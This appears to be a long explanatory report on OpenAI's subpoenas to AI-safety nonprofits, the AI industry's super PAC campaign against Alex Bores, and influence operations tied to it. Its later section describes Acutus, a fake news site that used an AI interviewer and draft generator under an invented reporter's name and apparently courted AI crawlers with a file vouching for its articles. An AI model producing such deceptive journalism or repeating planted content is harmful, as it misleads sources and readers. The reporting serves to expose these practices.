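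OpenAI could argue that any funding Musk gave to nonprofits was relevant because secret payments would have been part of the harassment it was suing over. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance, especially when the suspected links were so speculative. OpenAI's argument seems at least respectable for the demands about Musk's money, but it doesn't justify demanding every document about SB 53.

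Advocacy groups also have some protection under the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights organisation to hand over the names of its members in the state, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The protection extends to lawsuits between private parties because a court that enforces a company's subpoena is part of the government.

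In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states applied this to a political campaign. Two couples suing to overturn Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, had demanded internal messages from the campaign that promoted it, and the court blocked the demand. Under its test, a group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining or speaking freely. The side seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

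OpenAI's demands to identify every donor and to see Encode's internal discussions of SB 53 would have been hard to justify under that test. *Perry* protects a campaign's private deliberations but not everything it tells outsiders, so the better objection to the demand for Calvin's messages to legislators was that they had nothing to do with Musk. The privilege is also not absolute, so if OpenAI had found a payment from Musk to one of these groups, a narrow request about that payment might well have succeeded.

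*Perry* does not bind courts everywhere. Subpoena disputes generally go to a court near where the recipient must comply, so a judge in Oklahoma could have decided a dispute over Johnston's documents under a different appeals court's case law. A one-person nonprofit would have had to pay a lawyer to work out which rules applied.

### The magistrate's order

By late August, the court was reconsidering its earlier decision to allow discovery about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI. The judge cited how much the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". Musk's lawyers had complained of "expansive discovery" about the bid, and OpenAI had replied that its requests were targeted and "span weeks, not years", according to Malay Mail (2025).

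Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had temporarily blocked further discovery on Musk's bid and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg.

Critics of the subpoenas have slightly overstated this. Calvin said that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its behaviour in discovery, and Mowshowitz told Kwon that the judge had admonished the company for going so far beyond what it needed. The remark about scope generally supports them, but the order Koenig describes was about the bid and Meta, and none of the seven nonprofits has reported a ruling on its own subpoena.

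The order did weaken parts of the subpoenas, since the ninth demand in Encode's subpoena and the references to Meta in the second and third concerned subjects the court had just postponed. OpenAI kept issuing subpoenas. The Future of Life Institute received one on 2 October, more than a month after the order. Its president, Max Tegmark, had received his own in August.

### Costs without enforcement

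Issuing a subpoena costs a large company almost nothing, but the recipient has to find a lawyer, preserve its records, work out what the demands cover and answer by a deadline, even if it produces no documents. Grimmelmann noted that a thorough search and a motion to quash would be equally expensive. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 legal bill would have been more than a quarter of the Midas Project's revenue for the previous year.

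Johnston says he then tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. We have only his word for this, but it is plausible, because insurers care about the risk of legal bills even when the client is in the right. An investigative group without insurance has to think harder about what it publishes. OpenAI may never have intended this effect, and withdrawing the subpoena could not have undone it.

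The subpoenas also diverted attention. Calvin received his while the legislature was still debating SB 53, and said nothing about the full demands until Newsom had signed the bill because he did not want to distract from it. He called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique", since the press was now writing about them instead of about who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

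None of the people who spoke publicly stopped criticising OpenAI. The subpoenas could still have done harm, because there would be no record if a former employee decided not to talk to the Midas Project for fear of turning up in a document request.

### Was it intimidation?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that had not received a subpoena, said the tactic was "100 percent intended to intimidate". Nothing published supports that much certainty, and no internal OpenAI message about the purpose of the subpoenas has become public.

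Some evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI's suspicion was sincere, if far-fetched. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* describes a call on which an OpenAI representative suggested that the nonprofits opposing the restructuring were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to reveal themselves. OpenAI could also have gone further if it had only wanted to frighten people. The litigator Ray Seilie pointed out that it could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a day. Instead it asked only for documents, and Seilie took this as a sign that it really was looking for links to Musk.

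The visit to Calvin's home is weaker evidence of intimidation than it sounds. A sheriff's deputy knocked while Calvin was having dinner with his wife. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that this one had called ahead to arrange a time. The visit apparently still surprised Calvin, but he recalls fist-bumping the deputy and wishing him good night.

But Seilie's argument doesn't explain the demands about SB 53 and SB 1047. Neither bill would have stopped the restructuring, and OpenAI had its own interest in both. It had opposed SB 1047. Kwon said OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only offered comments, but Calvin says it asked Newsom to exempt any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which would have released OpenAI from most of the law. A record of whom Encode had persuaded, and how, would have helped OpenAI's lobbyists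 whether or not Musk was involved.

OpenAI's lawyers were probably looking for evidence of Musk's involvement, and probably did not mind if the subpoenas were painful for the people who received them. The subpoenas and their breadth are documented. The evidence that OpenAI intended to intimidate its critics is circumstantial, and the claim that Musk or Meta paid for the nonprofits' campaigns is an allegation.

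People inside OpenAI were uneasy too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought there was enough public material to fight him with. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him as saying that abuses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. Achiam considered the affair less serious than the company's earlier attempt to stop departing employees from criticising it, the policy that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to accept.

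Musk may have gained the most from the row. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, criticised the company's "dishonesty & intimidation tactics", and Musk's repost of her criticism drew almost 30 million views.

### The complaint about the Coalition

In 2025 OpenAI filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying and campaign finance laws. The complaint accused the group of hidden ties to Musk and "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act". Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) quotes O'Leary's letter and says it followed an attempt to subpoena the group.

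The complaint is documented, but it is only an accusation. Some of OpenAI's evidence for a link to Musk was flimsy. The Coalition's president, Jeffrey Gardner, prepared people for the law school entrance exam and lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI suspected a connection with Musk's car company and called Gardner a "prop". The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

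Still, asking a regulator was a better way to pursue this question than issuing a subpoena. The Commission can investigate whether a group that sponsors legislation has broken the disclosure rules, and it has no commercial interest in the group's private papers. The Coalition had named two funders but had not published a full list, so OpenAI was entitled to ask whether the law required more.

### How the case ended

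In October 2025 Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to hand over the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he added. OpenAI had not gone to court to make Encode comply. OpenAI completed its restructuring the same month. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other nonprofits remain uneasy about OpenAI's new structure.

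OpenAI kept pursuing Musk. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon also alleged in the request that Musk and Zuckerberg were working together against OpenAI, according to Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*.

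Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as the Daily Journal pointed out, so the verdict did not settle the complaint that the nonprofits shared with Musk.

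OpenAI now has a web page about its dispute with Musk. There, it says that journalists have reported on a "smear campaign" by Musk and his intermediaries, and that he coordinated with Zuckerberg to undermine OpenAI's mission. The page does not mention any of the seven nonprofits.

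## How has election money been used against politicians who side with safety groups?

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, spent $8.2 million in 2026 to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a New York legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Attack ads against politicians are ordinary politics, unlike subpoenas to bystanders. The seat was safe for Bores's party whoever won the primary, and both Bores and the head of a technology trade group saw the attack as a message to other politicians.

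### Where the money came from

Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and a16z launched the network in August 2025 with several smaller backers. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* lists among the backers the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir.

The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework for AI that creates jobs and protects users, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). When the network launched, The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that it also aimed to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive group that tracks the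 network's spending, doubts that the network wants any framework. He told Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, that the network opposes every specific proposal for what the framework would contain.

The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and to American Mission, which backs Republicans. In October 2026, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres.

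Published figures for the network's size range from $75 million to more than $140 million, largely because some are based on the network's announcements and others on money its federal committees received. The table's figures from filings come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White built on Federal Election Commission (FEC) records.

| Sum | Stage | What it covers |
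|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Announced | "Initial funding" at the launch, August 2025 |
| $125 million | Described as raised | Cooper's figure, before the June 2026 primary |
| More than $140 million | Described as raised | The network's own figure in April 2026, with affiliated groups |
| $75.1 million | Received | The lead committee, from FEC filings |
| $80.8 million | Received | All the network's federal committees, from FEC filings |
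| $37.6 million | Spent | Direct spending for or against candidates in 50 races, from FEC filings |
| Just over $20 million | Left over | The network's cash after the November election |

Most of the $100 million was still a promise when the network announced it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, a16z's founders, gave $25 million between them on 22 August 2025 and another $25 million in February 2026. The Brockmans gave $25 million on 12 September 2025. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million, and that in February it told The New York Times to expect the money by the end of March. The Brockmans never made that second donation, which would have brought the four donors' total to $100 million.

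The $140 million is harder to explain, since the federal committees reported only $80.8 million for the whole election cycle. The Brockmans' missing gift could account for $25 million of the gap if the network was counting pledges. The rest may have gone to state committees or to Build American AI, which does not publish its donors. No one outside the network can check this. The $125 million is probably an earlier figure for the same running total.

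Less than half of the $80.8 million went on direct spending for or against candidates. After subtracting the cash left in November, about $23 million went on other things. These include a $3 million transfer to a state committee in Florida, and presumably staff, consultants and polling. (White's tracker shows no cash remaining, which is hard to square with the $20 million that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports.)

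### What the law requires

The current system grew out of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. In 2026 Andreessen could give a candidate's own campaign at most $3,500 per election, but he had given Leading the Future $25 million.

Because super PACs must name their donors, reporters could see from the filings that the Brockmans' second gift had not arrived. Tracing an ad back to its donors is harder. A voter who sees a Think Big ad has to find the transfers from Leading the Future in Think Big's filings, then look up Leading the Future's donors.

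The network may also have hidden where its money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis of the filings, says that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The payments appear in public filings, but if the corporations passed the money on to other firms, the filings would not show who did the work. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

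The ban on coordination between campaigns and super PACs is narrow. To decide whether an ad is coordinated, the FEC considers who paid for it, its content, and how its sponsor dealt with the campaign. If a candidate asked a super PAC for an ad, or helped decide its content and where it would run, the ad counts as a contribution to the campaign, which a super PAC may not make. But a campaign can post its preferred messages on a public website, and a super PAC can read them there. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger and better enforced rules to make the spending "genuinely independent".

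The coordination rules cover a super PAC's dealings with candidates but not with its donors, so they would not stop Leading the Future from asking OpenAI which candidates to attack. When OpenAI says it does not direct the network, it is describing its own conduct, not a legal requirement.

### Fairshake and the use of fear

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Vlasto was Fairshake's main spokesman, and Moffatt also held a senior role there. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Obsolete, says that Chris Lehane "effectively created and helped run" Fairshake while he was at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and that Lehane still sits on Coinbase's board. Lehane's employer had subpoenaed Calvin, so Calvin is not a neutral source on him, but his account is not the only evidence that the two super PACs shared staff.

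The crypto industry spent $245 million on the 2024 elections, more than any other corporate interest, according to Cooper. Its best-known target, Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticised the industry, lost. The next year Congress passed the first federal crypto law, which the super PAC Fairshake supported. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) quotes Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, as saying in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Speaking anonymously to The New Yorker, someone familiar with Fairshake's strategy made the same threat more crudely.

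The method works roughly like this:

1. The group announces a fund large enough to swamp an ordinary congressional campaign.
2. It chooses a politician who is well known for the policy it dislikes and spends heavily to defeat them.
3. Its ads attack the target on whatever subject will cost the most votes.
4. Other politicians, who follow campaign money far more closely than voters do, learn who paid and why.
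5. Some of them decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and the group never has to spend anything against them.

The last step makes the method cheap, since one attack can influence hundreds of legislators. It also lets an attack work without changing the result of the race, as long as other politicians believe it did. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future's signal is that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

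Groups of this kind also reward friendly politicians by putting fairly small sums behind candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns the committees goodwill and improves their record. White calls this part of the method "back the winners." In 2024, a Coinbase-linked advocacy group endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of whom already held the seat. A win rate built this way is very weak evidence that the money helped.

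The ads need not mention AI, because voters and politicians are different audiences. An ad praising AI would probably backfire, since an NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. An ad attacking a candidate for regulating AI would be even worse. AI also ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, so other subjects were usually better.

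American Mission, for example, spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad called him a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Everything in an ad like this may be true, so Cooper goes too far in calling such messages almost certain to be dishonest. But voters who see the ad cannot tell why an AI network paid for it, while the lawmakers who will vote on AI bills can.

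### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer at Palantir, was a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly when he co-wrote the RAISE Act, a version of which became law in 2025. He then ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to win in November.

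According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), Bores's AI law had angered the network, which spent more than $7 million on ads against him before the vote. Some of the ads attacked his old job at Palantir, whose software helps the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he left over the company's work for ICE. His record at Palantir was a fair subject in a Democratic primary, but it is very unlikely to have been the network's reason for opposing him, since its backers include Palantir's co-founder.

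White's tracker shows how unusual this campaign was. The network spent $37.6 million directly, with $29.4 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. To the nearest $100,000, all of the $8.2 million went against Bores. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes the network as campaigning against candidates who want stricter regulation. It may have campaigned against others by backing their opponents, but the federal filings show direct attacks on only one politician. One would expect this pattern if the network wanted to make an example of someone.

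Bores also had AI money on his side. Estimates differ according to which committees they include:

| Source | Spending for Bores | Spending against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* | About $11 million, from Public First Action | $8 million |
| Stan | About $15 million, from the Public First network | More than $8.1 million |
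| Rogelberg | $19 million, from pro-safety super PACs together | $8 million |

By every count, the groups that favour AI rules outspent Leading the Future. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, also gave $10 million to support Micah Lasher, another Assembly member in the race.

The attacks made Bores better known. *The Verge*'s *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) reports that his popularity surged after the network targeted him. His campaign had not planned to centre on AI safety, but he came to present himself as the candidate powerful technology investors wanted to stop. He told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, he said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had decided to "make me an example".

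Lasher won the primary on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 39% and Bores had 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The gap was small enough that $8 million in attack ads could have changed the result. But Lasher had Nadler's support and Bloomberg's money, and observers had expected him to win. Without the attacks, Bores would have been less well known and might not have attracted the groups that spent even more to support him. It is therefore impossible to know whether Leading the Future caused his defeat or helped him come close to winning.

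The result did little for the network's policy goals, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. On election night he told both groups of AI donors that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

It is harder to judge whether the spending against Bores will deter other politicians. A state legislator might conclude that writing an AI law leads to $8 million in attack ads and defeat, or might notice that Bores also gained national attention and at least $11 million in support. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign in the result that future candidates would "cower" from supporting AI safety. But the article was written the day after the vote, and politicians seldom announce that they have dropped a bill.

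### The rest of the 2026 elections

By June the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races nationwide, according to a tally by the research group OpenSecrets, cited by the public radio station WYSU (2026). It had also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida, where state AI laws were in dispute. Candidates the network backed won a number of primaries, but most of those winners were likely to win anyway. Rogelberg reviewed both sides' spending across 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return".

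The network's lead committee still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that just 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. That may be right, but a group that wants allies in both parties also has good reason to stay out of the fight for control of Congress.

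In the competitive race where the network spent the most, its candidate lost. According to White's tracker, it spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she then lost to the Democratic incumbent.

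These defeats do not prove that AI money hurts a candidate. Democrats took control of Congress that night, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so widespread Republican losses were bound to worsen its results. White's much-quoted count, in which the industries' side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, covers crypto as well as AI and includes AI groups that disagree with one another.

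The most important result for this method came from a race in Ohio that had nothing to do with AI. Sherrod Brown, the senator whose defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, ran again and won, even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million against him. White argues that Fairshake's power depends on legislators fearing it, and that they now have much less reason to. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's method and reputation, so Brown's win weakens its threat too. The threat remains because the network still has money for the next race, and a first-time candidate in a primary is much easier to hurt than a famous former senator.

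Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI and its critics often mean different things when they argue about the company's ties to a political group. A company can help create a group, fund it, direct it, or simply let others believe that the group represents it.

OpenAI's leaders had a part in creating Leading the Future. Obsolete quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane, Brockman and a16z's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" the network. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls the network Lehane's "brainchild", but the published reporting shows only that he was one of several people involved at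 the start.

The Brockmans' $25 million is about a third of what the lead committee raised. OpenAI says they gave it in a personal capacity, but Brockman told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. The strongest sign that the company also paid is still a text message in which Nathan Leamer named OpenAI as a funder. Both organisations deny that it was one.

There is less evidence that OpenAI directs the network. OpenAI denies directing it and said in its June 2026 statement that it had no "visibility" into the network's operations. Lehane says he is not involved in daily decisions and has given the network no feedback since the launch. OpenAI and Lehane have an interest in denying this, but no document or witness contradicts them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that the network and the company's policy staff have "entirely opposite views on certain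 issues".

The RAISE Act seems to be one of those issues. By September, OpenAI was listing it among the laws it had supported, three months after Leading the Future had finished spending $8.2 million against the act's sponsor. This can be read as proof that OpenAI and Leading the Future are separate. A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI could take credit for supporting the law while legislators saw what happened to the man who wrote it. Theodore Schleifer, a New York Times reporter quoted by Obsolete, says that personal donations by executives let a company "have it both ways" by disowning or claiming them as convenient.

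Few people in Washington accept the distinction between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. This is one person's account, but the belief matters because a legislator who holds it will respond to the network's threats as if they came from OpenAI, whether or not the company was involved.

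OpenAI's staff also found the connection hard to accept. According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Jason Kwon previewed the June statement to employees on June 1. Ten days after OpenAI published it, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the network kept reflecting on the company and that he had no plans to donate more. In July some employees said they were jointly giving more than $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Brockman gave much the same reason in his message.

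Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, applied a different test from the company's. He wrote that, as he understood it, the network would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could still end it. He asked anyone who knew better to correct him, and according to Obsolete no one did, though silence on social media is weak evidence. a16z's founders have also given twice as much as the Brockmans and could presumably keep the network going without OpenAI's approval. The published record shows that OpenAI's leaders helped start Leading the Future and that its president helped pay for it. It is only alleged that the company chose Bores as a target or could have called off the attack.

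## Who ran the fake news site, the anonymous accounts and the paid influencers?

In spring 2026 reporters exposed a news site without named editors, several X accounts under invented names and a series of paid influencer videos, and linked all of them to Leading the Future or its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Federal filings show who paid for the ads against Alex Bores, but nobody has to file anything for an anonymous site or account. The same spring someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, and some of the industry's allies blamed AI safety advocates.

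### "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded Tyler Johnston an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen already had a title for the story and would take answers only in writing. Johnston could find no Michael Chen connected with the publication, The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI had also received an email from "Chen". Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* dates that email to February and gives the subject as "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

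Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects from pharmacy reform to nuclear energy. It named no writers or editors and described its work as "independent reporting". Johnston read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser and found parts of the private page its operators used. His best guess at how they made an article goes like this:

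1. An operator creates a topic and types in background information for the AI.
2. The operator suggests questions for an "AI interviewer", and a "reporter agent" uploads the answers it gets from sources.
3. A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" produces the article.
4. An automated reviewer scores the draft on matters such as style and the accuracy of quotations, and proposes corrections.
5. Someone deals with the corrections and clicks to publish.

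The site also exposed its records of the fourth and fifth steps. The median time between resolving an article's first and last corrections was 44 seconds, and the click to publish came a median of 10 seconds later. The timestamps record only clicks, so an editor could have read the draft carefully beforehand. But the automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles "needs_revision", and the operators published them anyway.

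At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, took part. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he believed was the work of independent journalists. He had probably been answering an AI interviewer. The code shows that the operators had one, but not that they used it on Fuller.

Besides criticising John Sherman's podcast remark about burning data centres, the article about him reported that one of his video clients had "privately indicated" it no longer worked with him, although none of the clients Acutus contacted agreed to comment. The article doesn't establish whether the client left because of the podcast. It also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit and complained that she "did not denounce the calls for violence", although she had simply not replied to the anonymous website.

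### How much can an AI detector prove?

Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

Detectors look for statistical patterns common in AI writing. They may wrongly flag a person who writes formulaic English, or miss AI text that someone has reworked. Johnston writes that Pangram "credibly claims" to almost never flag human writing as AI, but that is a company's claim about its own product.

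Still, such errors can't explain the total. If people had written all 94 articles and Pangram wrongly flagged one human article in ten, a poor rate for a detector, it would have flagged about nine. It classified about 65 as entirely AI-written. The result for Chen's email is weaker evidence because it concerns a single message.

A detector also can't show who was running the AI or whether an article is true. The code is better evidence of how Acutus worked, because it needs no statistics and anyone could look at it. Plenty of publications could openly use AI to write articles. Acutus's main deception was to send out questions from a reporter who apparently didn't exist and tell readers that the resulting articles were independent journalism.

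### From Acutus to Leading the Future

Johnston connects Acutus to the AI industry through two firms, Novus Public Affairs and Targeted Victory. The evidence for each link is different.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Novus ran Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, promoted the site and appeared in it; the articles suit Novus's clients | Circumstantial |
| Targeted Victory was a client of Novus | Novus's own client list | Documented, but not what the work was |
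| Targeted Victory is tied to Leading the Future | Zac Moffatt co-founded the firm and co-leads the network | Documented |
| A vendor of Leading the Future used Acutus | Leading the Future's statement | Documented |
| OpenAI paid for Acutus | Its president's gifts to Leading the Future | Circumstantial, and weak |

Johnston found only four posts on X linking to Acutus. Hynes had written one and reposted another. The site also had an unusual focus on New Hampshire, where Hynes is based, and one article quoted him praising the governor's housing policy for "cutting red tape". The state's home builders' association, which wanted that kind of deregulation, is a Novus client.

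So is PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group. In January 2026, Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage drug coverage for insurers. Ten days later, President Trump signed a law reforming them that PhRMA had lobbied for. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but the site's internal log of sources included "PhRMA statements".

Some of this could be coincidence, because a firm with many business clients will agree with a lot of pro-business articles, but the New Hampshire material is harder to explain that way. Johnston also notes that Hynes co-founded a news outlet in the state with other Republican operatives in 2010. This shows that he knew how to set one up, but it doesn't show much beyond that.

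Targeted Victory was a client of Novus and presumably paid it for something, but nobody outside the two firms knows what. It could have been articles about AI or work on a Senate race. Most retellings don't mention this uncertainty.

Targeted Victory's connection to the campaign against AI laws is much better established, and it goes beyond Moffatt. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced several of the firm's former executives:

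- Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was its vice president of public affairs.
- Jill Barclay, Build American AI's president in company filings, was a managing director.
- Josh Arnold joined a16z in 2025 and is registered to lobby on AI.

Leamer also runs the Digital First Project, part of a nonprofit called American Resolve. According to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Targeted Victory set up American Resolve, which appears to be a channel for funding the firm. Targeted Victory had earlier worked for Meta against TikTok. Johnston adds that Leading the Future's websites share legal and technical features with those of other Targeted Victory clients.

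None of these ties, though close, shows that Targeted Victory ordered an article from Acutus. People who have worked together often hire one another for ordinary reasons. A chain of inferences is also less likely to be right than any single step in it. If three independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time.

Leading the Future then said that a vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge" and had been dismissed, which made part of the chain unnecessary. Obsolete quotes the statement in full.

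Leading the Future thereby conceded that a contractor it was paying had used a fake news site. The work was presumably for the network's benefit, since a group would be unlikely to dismiss a contractor over work for an unrelated client. But the group did not name the vendor, identify the articles or say whether its money had paid for them. Its claim of ignorance rests on its word alone, though nobody has produced an email or an invoice that contradicts it.

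Acutus may have been a service that a public relations firm offered to many clients, including the AI industry's contractor. The word "used" fits this explanation particularly well. Only about 15% of the site's articles concerned AI, while others favoured the cryptocurrency lobby, cinema owners, natural gas companies and Republican candidates for the Senate. If Acutus was such a service, calling it "OpenAI's" news site would be wrong even if every connection Johnston drew was correct.

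Other accounts didn't keep these distinctions. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) told journalists that Leading the Future was "behind" the site, which goes further than Johnston did. Tom's Hardware also retold the story in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. All of this coverage rests on Johnston's investigation, so it doesn't strengthen the attribution.

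Acutus probably had few readers, since only four links to it appeared on X. It may have been written partly for language models. The site gave some AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, broad permission to copy it, and it included a file that described its articles to language models as "grounded in primary research". A chatbot that picked up such an article could repeat its claims to people who had never heard of Acutus, though no one has shown that this happened. According to Plagiarism Today, the site was still online in August but had published nothing since Johnston's article. Plagiarism Today also thought that Acutus was "almost certainly" not the only site of its kind.

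### Doomer Daylight, Doomers are dumb and John Doomer

Sherman and the lieutenant governor could at least see which site was attacking them, but people attacked by an anonymous account see only a stranger's name and may conclude that ordinary people dislike them.

Johnston lists Doomer Daylight, an anonymous account on X, among the voices linked to Leading the Future. He also says the same political operation used an anonymous account to target him with AI-written posts that imitated grassroots opposition to the industry's critics. Doomer Daylight's arguments resembled those of Leamer, Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the network's other leader. That resemblance alone would be weak evidence, because people who dislike "doomers" often repeat one another.

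Build American AI's admission about its vendor strengthens the case against "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", which Johnston and Taylor Lorenz exposed some weeks after the Acutus article. The admission doesn't show who wrote each post or whether anyone at Build American AI approved it.

The "Doomers are dumb" network of accounts openly took the industry's side. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the network's personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock critics of the industry.

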